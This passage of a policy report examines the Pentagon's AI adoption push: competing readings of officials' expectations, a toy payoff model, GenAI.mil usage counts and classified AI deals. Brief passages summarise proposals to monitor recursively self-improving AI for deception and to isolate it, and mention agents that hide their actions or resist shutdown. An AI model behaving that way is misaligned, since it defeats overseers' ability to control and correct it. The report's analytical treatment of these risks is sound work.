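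### Getting ready for far stronger AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI, describe two sizes of military advantage that superintelligence might give a country. It might gain "subnuclear dominance", for instance through a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's critical infrastructure but leaves its nuclear deterrent intact. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly", for instance by finding all of a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers. They also expect superintelligence to speed up every later military invention. They predict that states will sabotage one another's most threatening AI projects rather than wait.

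Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the department, made a more cautious case to a Senate subcommittee in the same month, March 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the world's best programmers. He called the arrival of AGI uncertain but plausible enough to plan for. The five problems are sudden "wonder weapons", broad shifts in national power, help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act on their own, and instability caused by the race to develop AGI. Both works predate the January 2026 AI strategy, and neither is evidence that Hegseth or Michael holds the same expectations.

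Someone who shared those expectations would have good reason to give many of the dull orders in that strategy, because a company can release a far better model overnight, but the department needs years to put in place what it needs to use it.

Data is the clearest example. Steckler recounts that in 2024 the manager of an Army AI project described the Army's data as in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. A model as good as the best human analyst would still have to find the records and get permission to read them. If the department waited for such a model before sorting out its data, it might spend the first two years of a decisive advantage organizing it.

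Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country's power will depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Mitre's million programmers would need an enormous number of chips, and the chips used for secret work would have to be in secure buildings. Data centres take a long time to plan and build, so an official who expected such a model in 2028 would want to start well before then.

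The government doesn't build frontier models, so it depends on the companies that do. Michael said he was shocked to discover how heavily the department relied on Anthropic's AI, according to Ma (2026). He later called it "irresponsible" to depend on any one partner, the Washington Examiner reports. Losing a supplier would cause disruption and expense if models are useful office tools, but it might be a disaster if the best model could decide a war. Someone who expects rapid progress would therefore want several suppliers under contract early.

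Expectations about AI progress matter most when judging the swift replacement of models. Microsoft took 18 months to get GPT-4 onto the government's secure cloud, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. If, for illustration, the length of task AI can finish doubled every six months, a department 18 months behind would be using models that manage tasks one-eighth as long as the newest ones can. If doubling took three years, the same delay would leave it with about 70 percent. The strategy's 30-day rule for new models is therefore worth much more to someone who expects fast progress. Among Hegseth's public orders, it is probably the best support for the preparation reading, but it isn't strong support, because staff with the latest chatbot at home will complain about an old one at work however AI develops.

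Hendrycks and colleagues make the connection with adoption themselves. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany adopted it more systematically and did better with it in the Second. Even if a superintelligence designed a perfect missile defence, they add, how fast a country could build it might depend on the factories it already had. Their near-term priorities for the military are a secure supply of drones, AI in command and control, and AI in offensive cyber operations. Hegseth took up the first two within four months, in his 2025 memos on the Army and on drones. The overlap could easily come from the war in Ukraine rather than from any thought about superintelligence, since Michael often points to the robots fighting on the front line there.

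In a spoken version of his testimony, Mitre recommended a programme that partly resembles the push. He wanted the government to understand the current state of the technology, look for military applications, and give operators AI, along with enough computing power and the right networks. But he also wanted it to plan in advance for a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises, called Day After AGI, that rehearse responses to such events. With someone playing the National Security Advisor, participants work out what the government should do in a crisis that is also a sign of a transformative future. The department's public orders contain nothing so specific.

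Hendrycks and colleagues describe in more detail what control would involve. They worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and keep producing better successors. They would cut such systems off from outside networks, monitor them for deception, limit their hacking ability and have people review their work. They admit that these measures would slow development, because testing uses chips that could have been training models and thorough human review limits the systems to human speed. They warn that governments under competitive pressure may neglect the safeguards. So a shortage of safeguards doesn't prove that officials expect little from AI, since they may expect a great deal and be afraid of coming second.

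People who take AGI seriously also disagree about whether hurrying is wise. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains opposing views. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, when states misjudge what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, who expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, thinks speed itself is the danger because it makes companies and countries cut corners. James Fearon doubts that even AGI would let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. An official who accepts that AGI is near could therefore race ahead, slow down, or carry on much as before, depending on which of the three they believe.

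The premise about adoption doesn't separate the two camps either. Mitre cited Horowitz's book when he told senators that adopting a technology matters more than achieving the breakthrough first, and he and Horowitz are both editors of the RAND volume on the AGI race. If Hegseth quotes diffusion theory, that is therefore very weak evidence of how strong he thinks AI will get.

### No forecast at all

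Michael has also justified haste by pointing to AI progress that has already happened. In December 2025 he told reporters that AI was harder for ordinary consumers to get when the department created the CDAO. Since then, he said, Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google had invested heavily in it, capabilities had grown enormously, and "we're just catching up to that", as DefenseScoop reports. A month later he promised that the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry", in a statement that both ExecutiveGov and GovCIO Media carried.

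That is a promise to follow the industry, and it can be made without a view about where the industry is going. A pension that rises with inflation works the same way, since nobody has to predict prices to write the rule. The promise also fits Jake Glassman's admission that he couldn't see six months ahead.

The continuity between administrations is another reason to doubt that a new forecast is behind the push. Defense One (2026) notes that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also emphasised adopting commercial frontier models rapidly, although the 2026 strategy is far more specific about how to do it. Al Majalla counts the 2026 strategy as the third of its kind in four years. If officials had formed a new belief about AI in between, one might expect a bigger change than a longer list of tasks. However, both administrations may have held the same belief and written little of it down.

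The department leaves capability to the companies, and Mitre points out that the leading AI laboratories are working hard to build AGI. By promising to keep pace with them, the department has committed itself to adopting AGI if the companies build it, without deciding whether it expects AGI to arrive. It would get the new models within weeks, with whatever precautions the companies had taken.

A less charitable version of the no-forecast reading is that the push is largely for show. Its possible audiences include Congress, which sets the budget, voters who want a leaner government, and Chinese planners. Annett and Giordano come closest to this when they call American leadership in AI an "external signaling mechanism", meaning that it affects the standards allies adopt and how adversaries see American strength. But they also call it a "force multiplier" inside the military, and they take the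 change in how commanders will make decisions very seriously. The idea that signalling is the main purpose is this reference's extension of their phrase.

The way the department presents its numbers gives the idea some support. In *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, Rogelberg (2026) presents the increase as delivering, a year late, what DOGE, the cost-cutting drive Elon Musk led in 2025, had promised. She adds that adoption was still under half. Growth rates look most impressive when they start from almost nothing. For example, an organisation where AI use rose from 2 percent of staff to about 38 percent could announce the same 1,775 percent increase.

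Critics of the push have different suspicions. The Nation argues that the department presents the removal of controls as necessary to stay ahead of China. It predicts flawed weapons and exorbitant prices. In *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung say it remains to be seen whether a realistic strategy will govern the use of AI. Neither piece calls the push a signal, but if there is no strategy behind the hurry, politics and budgets are obvious possible explanations.

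Showmanship doesn't explain the duller parts of the push, though, such as data catalogues, which have little appeal to voters. When Hegseth gives an office seven days to justify withholding its records, the most likely explanation is that he wants the records. Officials can also advertise something they sincerely believe, so evidence of signalling doesn't show that they have no forecast for AI.

An official with no forecast and one who thinks AI will improve slowly would be hard to tell apart in day-to-day work, because both would buy the newest model and give it to their staff. The difference might show only when a model did something nobody had planned for. The official who expected a slowly improving tool would find that his rules no longer fitted, while the one with no forecast would have assumed all along that the rules would need rewriting.

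### Why speed alone can't reveal the belief

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose an official has to choose between adopting AI slowly, adopting it fast, and adopting it fast while also preparing for a loss of control. Suppose also that AI will either keep improving in small steps or become transformative. The scores below are invented and represent how well the country does for each choice in each future. Only their relative sizes matter.

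| Choice | AI stays incremental | AI becomes transformative |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 4 | 2 |
| Fast adoption | 6 | 8 |
| Fast adoption plus preparation | 5 | 12 |

Preparation loses one point if AI stays incremental, because the money and staff could have gone elsewhere. It gains four points if AI becomes transformative, because the country keeps control of its most powerful systems.

Let *p* be the official's probability that AI becomes transformative. The expected score of each choice is its two scores weighted by their probabilities:

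- Slow adoption: 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p*
- Fast adoption: 6(1 − *p*) + 8*p* = 6 + 2*p*
- Fast adoption plus preparation: 5(1 − *p*) + 12*p* = 5 + 7*p*

Fast adoption is better than slow adoption whatever the probability *p* of transformative AI, so officials who put *p* at 1 percent and those who put it at 90 percent will both hurry. Outside observers therefore can't tell from the Pentagon's speed alone which estimate its leaders hold.

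Preparation is better evidence of what an official expects from AI. It scores higher than plain fast adoption when 5 + 7*p* is greater than 6 + 2*p*, or when *p* is above 0.2. At a probability of 5 percent, preparation scores 5.35 and plain fast adoption scores 6.1. At 50 percent, the scores are 8.5 and 7. With these payoffs, an official who prepares must think the chance of transformative AI is at least 20 percent, and one who doesn't must think it is at most 20 percent.

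The threshold equals the loss from preparing in the incremental future, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from preparing in the transformative one. Here that is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. If preparation scored 3 instead of 5 when AI stayed incremental, the threshold would rise to 3 ÷ (3 + 4), or about 0.43. Even someone who believed quite strongly in transformative AI might then decide not to prepare.

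Brundage's worry changes the result in the other direction. Suppose that rushing without preparation into a transformative future leads to a catastrophic accident and scores 0 instead of 8. The gain from preparation rises to 12 points and the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 13, about 0.08. Fast adoption is also no longer better in every case, because without preparation it does worse than slow adoption when *p* is above 0.5. An unprepared rush would then be evidence that the official either doesn't accept these payoffs or doesn't think transformative AI is likely.

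Preparation can also be the worse choice however likely the transformative future is. If the safeguards slowed the country so much that a rival got ahead, fast adoption with preparation might score only 7 in that future, one point less than fast adoption without it. Even an official certain that AI would transform war would then skip the safeguards. So someone might expect superintelligence and still accept Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

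Preparation might also be worthwhile with the AI of 2026. Steckler argues that trust will determine how widely troops use AI, and that careless removal of testing could discourage adoption. If better control made people use present-day models more, preparation could score 6.5 instead of 5 in the incremental future and would be the best choice at any probability, including zero. An official may therefore fund control research only because they want chatbots that work.

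So whether officials prepare for an outcome doesn't by itself show how likely they think it is. Inferring that also requires knowing what they think they would give up by preparing and what they think preparing would prevent.

### Where the readings part

The three readings predict different things on four points.

1. **What people use the platform for.** If officials see AI as a tool, GenAI.mil should mostly help staff draft, summarise, search and plan, and managers should care about the time it saves. If they are preparing for much stronger AI, some teams should be using the newest models to attempt things that don't work yet, such as long operations by agents, and reporting what the models can suddenly do. If they have no forecast, use should follow whatever the suppliers release, and a show for outsiders would favour large user counts over results. Routine use is weak evidence against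 preparation, since three million people will have paperwork in any future.

2. **What the offices are built to do.** Spreading a tool takes trainers, software engineers and buyers. Preparing for transformative AI takes people whose job is to test new models for dangerous or decisive abilities, and others who plan for the day one appears. An organisation that leaves capability to the companies would mostly need staff to manage contracts with them. Offices are expensive to set up and staff, which makes them better evidence than speeches, although a new name on the door costs very little.

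3. **How officials treat safeguards.** Someone introducing a tool worries about wrong answers, leaked data and misidentified targets. Someone preparing for far stronger AI also worries about agents that hide what they are doing or resist being switched off. An official without a forecast may leave both to the supplier and the law. As the payoff example shows, missing safeguards could also come from a strong believer who thinks they cost too much time, so the reasons officials give for removing a safeguard matter as much as the removal.

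4. **What officials say when someone asks.** A direct answer with a date, a probability or a named capability would support the preparation reading more than months of usage figures. A statement that AI is just another tool would count against it. If an official changes the subject to China or to the pace of adoption, he may have no forecast, or he may have one that is classified. Talk is cheap, but in this case it may have effects of its own. Karl Mueller argues in the RAND volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever the technology can really do, so Chinese planners might respond to an American boast about superintelligence even if nobody in the department meant it.

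## What GenAI.mil is and what it has been used for

GenAI.mil is a website where service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial AI models at work. Far more people in the department have used it than have been involved with drone swarms or battle-management agents. The three readings lead to different predictions on four points, the first of which is what people use the site for.

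### What staff can do on it

The platform opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. The department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on 31 August 2026. As a rough guide, a defense official cited by Military Times suggests Gemini for search and ChatGPT for work with a lot of text. Staff can chat with a model, upload files, sort them into projects, and save customised chatbots for recurring tasks.

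They may use it with controlled unclassified information (CUI), which isn't secret but which the government still has to protect, such as a unit's maintenance schedule or technical drawings of a part. The department gives each cloud service an Impact Level, which sets how sensitive the data on it may be. GenAI.mil has Level 5, the highest for sensitive data that isn't classified, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The rating covers data security, not the accuracy of the models' answers.

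The Navy still forbids its people to enter personally identifiable information or health records, so a sailor who wants help with an award nomination has to remove the personal details first. It is harder to use a rule to stop an AI system from producing sensitive information by combining its sources. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom imagines a system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness figures and deployment plans, all properly protected. If someone asks which units will be in trouble over the next 60 days, the system could write an assessment of military weaknesses that appears in none of the documents and might be more sensitive than any of them.

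Gemini can use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents for the passages closest in meaning to the user's question and sends them to the model with the question. The model then bases its answer on those passages. If the set includes the current travel regulation, a clerk who asks about travel claims should get an answer drawn from it rather than from the model's training data. Gemini can do the same with results from Google Search. The War Department overstated the benefit when it said in its launch announcement that this would "ensure outputs are reliable". The search may return last year's regulation or miss the paragraph with the exception, and a model can misread the right passage.

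Staff can also build agents. They typically use a tool called Agent Designer, where they describe a task in ordinary language, attach the documents the agent should rely on, test the agent and share it with colleagues. Users who can write scripts can also use an interface that lets their own programs send requests to a model automatically. Major Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said in July that the department would soon widen this access, according to MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*.

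Counts of these agents vary. Jake Glassman, an official, told a conference on 23 April that staff had built 100,000 in two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). An unnamed official had earlier said it took five weeks. On 14 May, Cameron Stanley told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the platform had deployed over 60,000, while Michael told the same hearing that people had built 100,000, according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. Those two figures could both be right if some of the agents built had not been deployed. In June the Department of War (2026) put the number at "hundreds of thousands", but on 30 June Stanley said it was more than 100,000, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley*.

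The counts don't show how many of the agents are still in use, or how many would meet the usual definition of an agent. Stanley gives two examples, one that looks up requirements in the US Code and one that gives guidance on the law of armed conflict. Both sound more like reference tools than agents that complete tasks on their own. Still, the second could matter outside the office, since a wrong answer about whom soldiers may lawfully attack is worse than one about travel claims.

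### Orders to use it

Hegseth announced the platform in a memo to all staff on the day it opened. He told them to log in, learn the system and build it into their daily work immediately, and said AI should be "in your battle rhythm every single day" (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). Posters went up around the Pentagon. In an email quoted on Joint Base San Antonio's website, he called the launch "a giant step toward mass AI adoption".

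In a January memo, the Navy made GenAI.mil the required generative AI platform for controlled unclassified information (CUI) in the Navy and Marine Corps, and gave their commands until 30 April 2026 to move to it. By 2 February, every military service except the Coast Guard had declared GenAI.mil its preferred platform, DefenseScoop reports. The Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security in peacetime.

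Glassman said leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil, and staff were "pressurized to use it" because the department had lost people through its resignation programme while the war with Iran added work. Many people probably like the platform, but the user count reflects compliance as well as demand, because it includes any sailor who uses GenAI.mil only because her command has dropped the alternatives.

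### How many people use it

The department announced in February that GenAI.mil had passed one million "unique users". Such a count normally includes everyone who has logged in at least once, even someone who tried Gemini in December and never returned, so it can only go up.

Officials have since given figures that seem to measure something else. On 12 June, Michael told the Hudson Institute that one and a half million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported the figure as 1.5 million daily users. On 22 September, James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million used it "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).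 Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a claim by the department's top AI officer that the platform had more than two million users in a single week.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What the speaker or reporter said it counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 1.1 million | Unique users to date | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | Over 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | DefenseScoop, citing Glassman |
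| 14 May | Over 1.2 million | Users | Stanley |
| 14 May | 1.4 million | People the platform had attracted | Rev, quoting Michael |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People using AI every day | DefenseScoop, quoting Michael |
| June | Over 1.6 million | Staff who "have used" it | Department of War |
| 30 June | 1.7 million | Users | Edwards, citing Stanley |
| 31 August | Over 1.7 million | Unique users | Military Times |
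| 22 September | 1.7 million | People who "have used" it | Harper, quoting Mazol |
| About 23 September | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

Michael's 1.5 million is almost certainly a cumulative total. It falls between the 1.4 million he gave in May and the 1.6 million the department gave later in June, which explicitly counted everyone who had used the platform. The number of prompts also makes a daily figure unlikely. Michael testified in May that users had entered over 69 million prompts in five months, or about 440,000 a day. Even if every prompt had come from a different person, the platform would have averaged fewer than half a million users a day. Use was presumably growing, but it would have had to more than triple within a month to reach 1.5 million people a day.

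The September figure of two million users in one week is harder to explain, because Mazol gave 1.7 million as the total who had ever used the platform. Either one figure is wrong or they count different things. At first sight, Mazol's seems more likely to be wrong, because officials had been giving it since the end of June. Between 2 February and 30 June the total grew by about 28,000 a week, and another 12 weeks at that rate would have brought it to slightly over two million by 22 September. So "two million" may well be the up-to-date cumulative total, with "in one week" added by mistake, much as "every day" was in June. It could also be a count of visits. If it were two million different people, nearly everyone who had ever tried GenAI.mil would have had to use it that week.

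The best available estimate of regular use is therefore Mazol's half a million people, about one in six of the department's three million. His figure is loose, since he said only that this many "seem to be" using AI daily. If each entered only three prompts a day, the platform would handle 1.5 million a day, more than three times its average up to May. That is possible, given the two new chatbots added in August, but it would be a steep rise.

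### The 80,000 who came before

Michael and Mazol compare these totals with the 80,000 people who used AI in the department before GenAI.mil. The 1,775 percent increase in Rogelberg's headline equals the rise from 80,000 to 1.5 million.

Michael and Mazol date the 80,000 figure differently. Michael said in June that it was the number of AI users in December 2025, at or just before the launch. Mazol said it was the number "when we came in", in the second Trump administration, which would put it at least several months earlier. If Mazol is right, the comparison credits GenAI.mil with any users that older tools gained during 2025.

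Those older tools included NIPRGPT, built by the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army's CamoGPT, and Ask Sage, a commercial product. Mazol mentioned "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force laboratory and elsewhere, so his 80,000 presumably includes NIPRGPT, but neither he nor Michael broke the number down by tool. The 80,000 may also count only active users, while the 1.5 million counts everyone who ever logged in to GenAI.mil. A fair comparison would use log-in records from all three older tools, count each person once, and define users the same way as for GenAI.mil. If the 80,000 were regular users, they should be compared with Mazol's half a million, which would make the increase about sixfold.

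Some of the increase comes from people who already used AI switching to GenAI.mil. According to Task & Purpose, the Army's doctrine writers began with CamoGPT because it was the only tool that could handle controlled unclassified information, and now use the commercial models on GenAI.mil. They use AI to generate ideas, correct grammar and analyse reports from exercises.

### Did the newest models arrive within 30 days?

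The department announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the platform, and staff could first use it on 31 August, 203 days later. In mid-June, OpenAI had expected to launch it in July. Grok went live on the same day as ChatGPT, 231 days after Hegseth promised on 12 January that it would arrive that month. The department's August announcement shows that Grok was not yet on the platform in February, although MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* described it that month as already there.

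The strategy's 30-day rule, model parity, covers the time from a model's public release until the department can deploy it. It doesn't count from the announcement that a supplier will join, so these long delays don't necessarily break the rule. For example, if the version of ChatGPT that went live on 31 August had been released on 5 August, the department would have met the standard with four days to spare, despite the 203-day wait. If that version dated from April, the department would have missed the standard by months. Gemini was available from the first day, but it would fall behind if the department didn't update it.

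To apply the test, an outsider needs to know which model version staff could use on a given date. The product names "Gemini for Government", "ChatGPT Mil" and "Grok for Government" don't identify the version, because a company can replace the model and keep the name. The department would have to publish a log of each version's public release date and the date it reached GenAI.mil. There is no obvious reason to keep this secret, since the models are on general sale.

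Any model that OpenAI released to the public between the strategy's date and the end of July missed the 30-day mark on GenAI.mil, because the platform had no OpenAI models yet. The same goes for Grok. For almost its first nine months, the platform could have offered the latest models from one company at most. Hegseth's rule covers the whole department, though, and staff may have had newer models elsewhere through other contracts.

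Security checks account for some of the delay. A former defense official told Defense One that preparing a model for GenAI.mil involves testing with the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, and the National Security Agency. If those agencies examine every new version as thoroughly as a new supplier, 30 days will be very tight. If they approve the service once and let the company update the model inside it, new versions could follow within days. The department is also trying out AI agents on the paperwork for an "authority to operate", the approval any software needs to run on military networks. Stanley said people now type out "massive pages of documents" each time.

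Of the public orders, Hegseth's order on model parity best supported the reading that the Pentagon was preparing for future AI, but eight months after he issued it, nobody outside the department could tell whether it was working. An official who thought a lag of a few months might decide a war would surely want to know how long the lag was, but might well prefer to keep that from China.

### An order written in six weeks

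The department's favourite example of what GenAI.mil can do comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters at Fort Bragg that commands several divisions. The corps used the platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise set in the area of US Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean. Nine writers finished it in six weeks. The department told Congress in May that this work traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months, Military Times reports.

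An operations order sets out for subordinate units the situation, what they have to achieve, how the commander intends to do it, and how supplies and communications will work. At corps level it has long annexes on subjects like intelligence, artillery and medical care, and the annexes have to agree with one another. If a battery is on one side of a river in the artillery annex, its ammunition can't go to the other side in the supply annex. A language model could plausibly help a lot, because it can turn a commander's notes into the standard format, adapt old annexes and look for contradictions.

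It is unclear how much it helped. Ten days before the hearing, a Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the work usually took nine to 12 months, and described it as corps and division orders. The corps worked a little over four times as fast if the usual time was six months, and almost nine times as fast if it was 12. Because the usual time can double depending on who is speaking, the figure probably comes from someone's memory or a planning calendar rather than a record of hours worked.

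Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort. Nine writers working full time for six weeks put in 54 writer-weeks. Suppose the larger staff would have been 25 people. If each had spent one day a week on the order for six months, they would have put in 130 writer-weeks, and the AI-assisted team needed a bit less than half the labour. If all 25 had worked on it full time for nine months, they would have put in 975 writer-weeks, about 18 times as much as the AI-assisted team. Exercise staffs often spend months waiting for the next planning conference or another headquarters' input, and a small team working only on the order might have avoided much of that delay without AI.

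Verifying the gain would require comparing the hours logged on earlier orders of similar size with the hours spent on this one, including time spent checking and correcting the model's text. Experienced planners would need to compare the finished order with older ones without knowing which was which. The divisions that received it could report how many errors they found and how often they had to ask what a passage meant. The best test would be to give a second team of nine six weeks to do the same assignment without AI. Even a well-documented success would need to be repeated elsewhere, because this corps has worked with AI for years and is not a typical headquarters.

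The results of a smaller case are mixed, which makes them more believable. In April, a brigade took part in a realistic battle simulation at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Bell, one of its officers, told Breaking Defense (2026) that with AI the brigade could send out a warning order, the early notice that lets lower units start preparing, less than half an hour after receiving the division's order. The staff used the time saved to play through the coming battle. Bell didn't find AI helpful for devising courses of action, which enthusiasts often present as one of its main battlefield uses, but he thought it could test courses of action that people had devised. Breaking Defense didn't name the tool. If the corps had the same experience, the model helped the nine writers write faster, but they still did most of the thinking.

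*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, published by the US Army War College, compares GenAI to early tanks and aircraft, which needed a support system and new doctrine before they became effective. It warns that claims of war-winning effects made this early are likely to mislead unless someone soberly studies how the technology affects doctrine and resources.

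### Reports to Congress and other paperwork

The other examples are more modest. Glassman had a report due to Congress and too few people left to write it, so he told the team to use GenAI.mil and do their best. A week later they told him the report was their best in five years. He didn't identify it. In June, Michael described an official who loads all the papers for an annual report onto the platform and has a draft in five hours instead of 200. He seems to have meant this as an illustration of how people use the platform, not as a measurement.

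The praise for Glassman's report came from the people who wrote it. Congress orders such reports to find out what the department is doing, and a readable draft assembled from last year's papers could still leave out a programme that fell behind schedule. The committee staff who have to use the report would be better judges of it.

The most detailed figures come from Captain Ryan Hetrick's GenAI task force, which sends engineers to units to build tools with the people who will use them, sometimes on GenAI.mil and sometimes on other military platforms. At Fort Campbell, his team made an agent that cut a cyber task for the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, for the White House's World Cup task force, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are the team's own numbers, but each is for a defined task that someone could time again.

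Such timings are scarce. Glassman said there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with PCs. He has a point, but without such metrics, the funding rule in Hegseth's strategy would have to be applied almost entirely on the basis of usage. Glassman also said that the share of staff on the platform wasn't the number that most concerned him, because many staff are mechanics with little use for it.

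### What users complain about

Users liked the platform for memos, slides and award packages but wondered whether it could do much else, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, which draws partly on reporting by DefenseScoop. Some saw it as an ordinary commercial product rather than the "force multiplier" the department had promised, and some asked what it offered beyond NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and Ask Sage. Others worried about made-up or biased answers and leaks of sensitive data. Some of them also worried about the Google Search feature, which the department presented as a safeguard, because information from a poor web page could end up in an official document.

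A defense official called the platform "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". The department says adding ChatGPT and Grok helps prevent such lock-in. The additions give staff a choice of chatbots, but an office that has built 50 agents in Google's tool may have to rebuild them to switch to OpenAI's.

After the launch, some officials and troops complained that there was little training, DefenseScoop reports. By Stanley's figures for May, 30,000 people had been trained and there were 1.2 million users, or one person trained for every 40 users. Michael said that by June 50,000 had signed up for training and there was a waiting list. Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, thinks training matters more for adoption than the technology does. He said some Marines "just jump in", while others are very hesitant and need leaders to show them how it helps with their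 own jobs. Diffusion research would predict this. The shortage of training also suggests that the department bought access for three million people well before it could teach them.

Michael isn't very worried about the risks. He said in June that the policies and guardrails are written down and that the users in question are "the average employee", not troops in the Middle East. He compared the platform to a web browser, which also has rules and can also be misused, and said "It's not that different." The comparison arguably holds for an office chatbot in 2026, though a chatbot, unlike a browser, can make up a regulation. It is harder to square with his expectation that the next few models will transform war.

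### The classified networks

On 1 May the department announced agreements with AI and computing companies to use their products on classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Good Morning America lists seven, leaving out Oracle. Anthropic was not included because of a dispute over limits on military use. The stated aims were to combine data, improve officers' understanding of events and help them make decisions in "complex operational environments".

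These agreements are easy to confuse with GenAI.mil. Edwards, citing Defense One, writes that the platform already hosted products from several of the companies at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are for classified data. Military Times describes it as a Level 5 platform for unclassified work, separate from the classified AI meant for combat. The Military Times description fits better with what officials said. On 30 June Stanley was still "looking at" taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, and in September Mazol said the department was going to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks. Hegseth had ordered this extension in January.

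AI is closest to combat on those networks. The Maven Smart System had over 50,000 users in May, a small fraction of GenAI.mil's total. Stanley credited it and a related data platform with speeding up the strikes on Iran. Michael said in June that people still drew up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI could help choose when to strike, based on the weather and the position of friendly forces. The Washington Post had reported that Maven, combined with Claude, suggested hundreds of targets. Both accounts could be true if human specialists approve a list that includes the software's suggestions, but that list would not be fully independent of AI.

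The classified work also needs its own computers, since the department can't run it on an ordinary commercial cloud. The department has asked Congress for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for this and other AI work, under the name AI Arsenal. Stanley's written statement describes three tiers of computing, from units of up to one megawatt that troops could take into the field to national centres of more than 100 megawatts. The largest would let the department train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data.

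This is some of the better evidence for the preparation reading. Helping staff write job descriptions doesn't require the department to train giant models of its own, and $30 billion is a large investment. However, Michael explained the request to Congress as infrastructure for "many, many more tasks" done by AI. If a million people run agents all day and analysts do the same on secret networks, the department will need far more computing power even if the models never improve.

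Stanley raised a similar concern in September: "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity." His answer was to choose models of the right size for each job and so reduce the cost of running them. This is sensible, because a smaller, older model is often good enough to summarise a meeting, but it is at odds with the enthusiasm for always having the newest model.

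### How far office work can test the readings

The use of GenAI.mil largely fits the tool reading. People draft, search and summarise with it, and officials talk about hours saved and staff they no longer have. In June, Michael described the goal as catching up with "what's basic in the commercial world", which fits the no-forecast reading equally well. The department keeps announcing larger user totals but times few of the tasks those users do, which gives some support to the suspicion of showmanship. But Hetrick's engineers in their tent weren't trying to impress anyone, and Michael says the department studies what people use the platform for and spreads the useful examples.

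The public examples from GenAI.mil give little support to the preparation reading. They are about doing known work faster, and none involves trying new models on jobs that earlier ones had failed at.

At least one official in the department does think about sudden jumps in AI ability. In May, Michael talked on CNBC about Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding hidden software flaws that Anthropic said it wouldn't release it to the public. He called it "a separate national security moment" and said the government had to harden its networks. He treated it as a matter for the whole government, separate from the department's chatbots, so anyone looking only at GenAI.mil would have missed it.

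The platform's security rating limits what observers can learn from it. Planners who wanted to test an AI-run cyber campaign would do so on a classified network and wouldn't announce the results publicly. Mass use of chatbots might even be part of preparing for more capable AI. An official who expected very capable agents in 2028 could reasonably want a million people to have learned by then how to instruct an AI and catch its mistakes, and the simplest way to teach them would be to let them practise on memos.

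## How the AI offices were reorganised, and for what purpose

Until August 2025, the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary, who handles the department's day-to-day management. It then moved under Emil Michael, in one of several changes that put him in charge of most of the department's technology offices. GenAI.mil opened less than four months later. The purpose of the new structure is some evidence of what its designers expect of AI.

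### From the deputy secretary to the technology chief

The department set up its first central AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, in 2018, under its chief information officer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the centre coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year and worked on problems such as predicting when equipment would need repair. On 8 December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, ordered the department to create the CDAO as the centre's successor and had the new office report to her.

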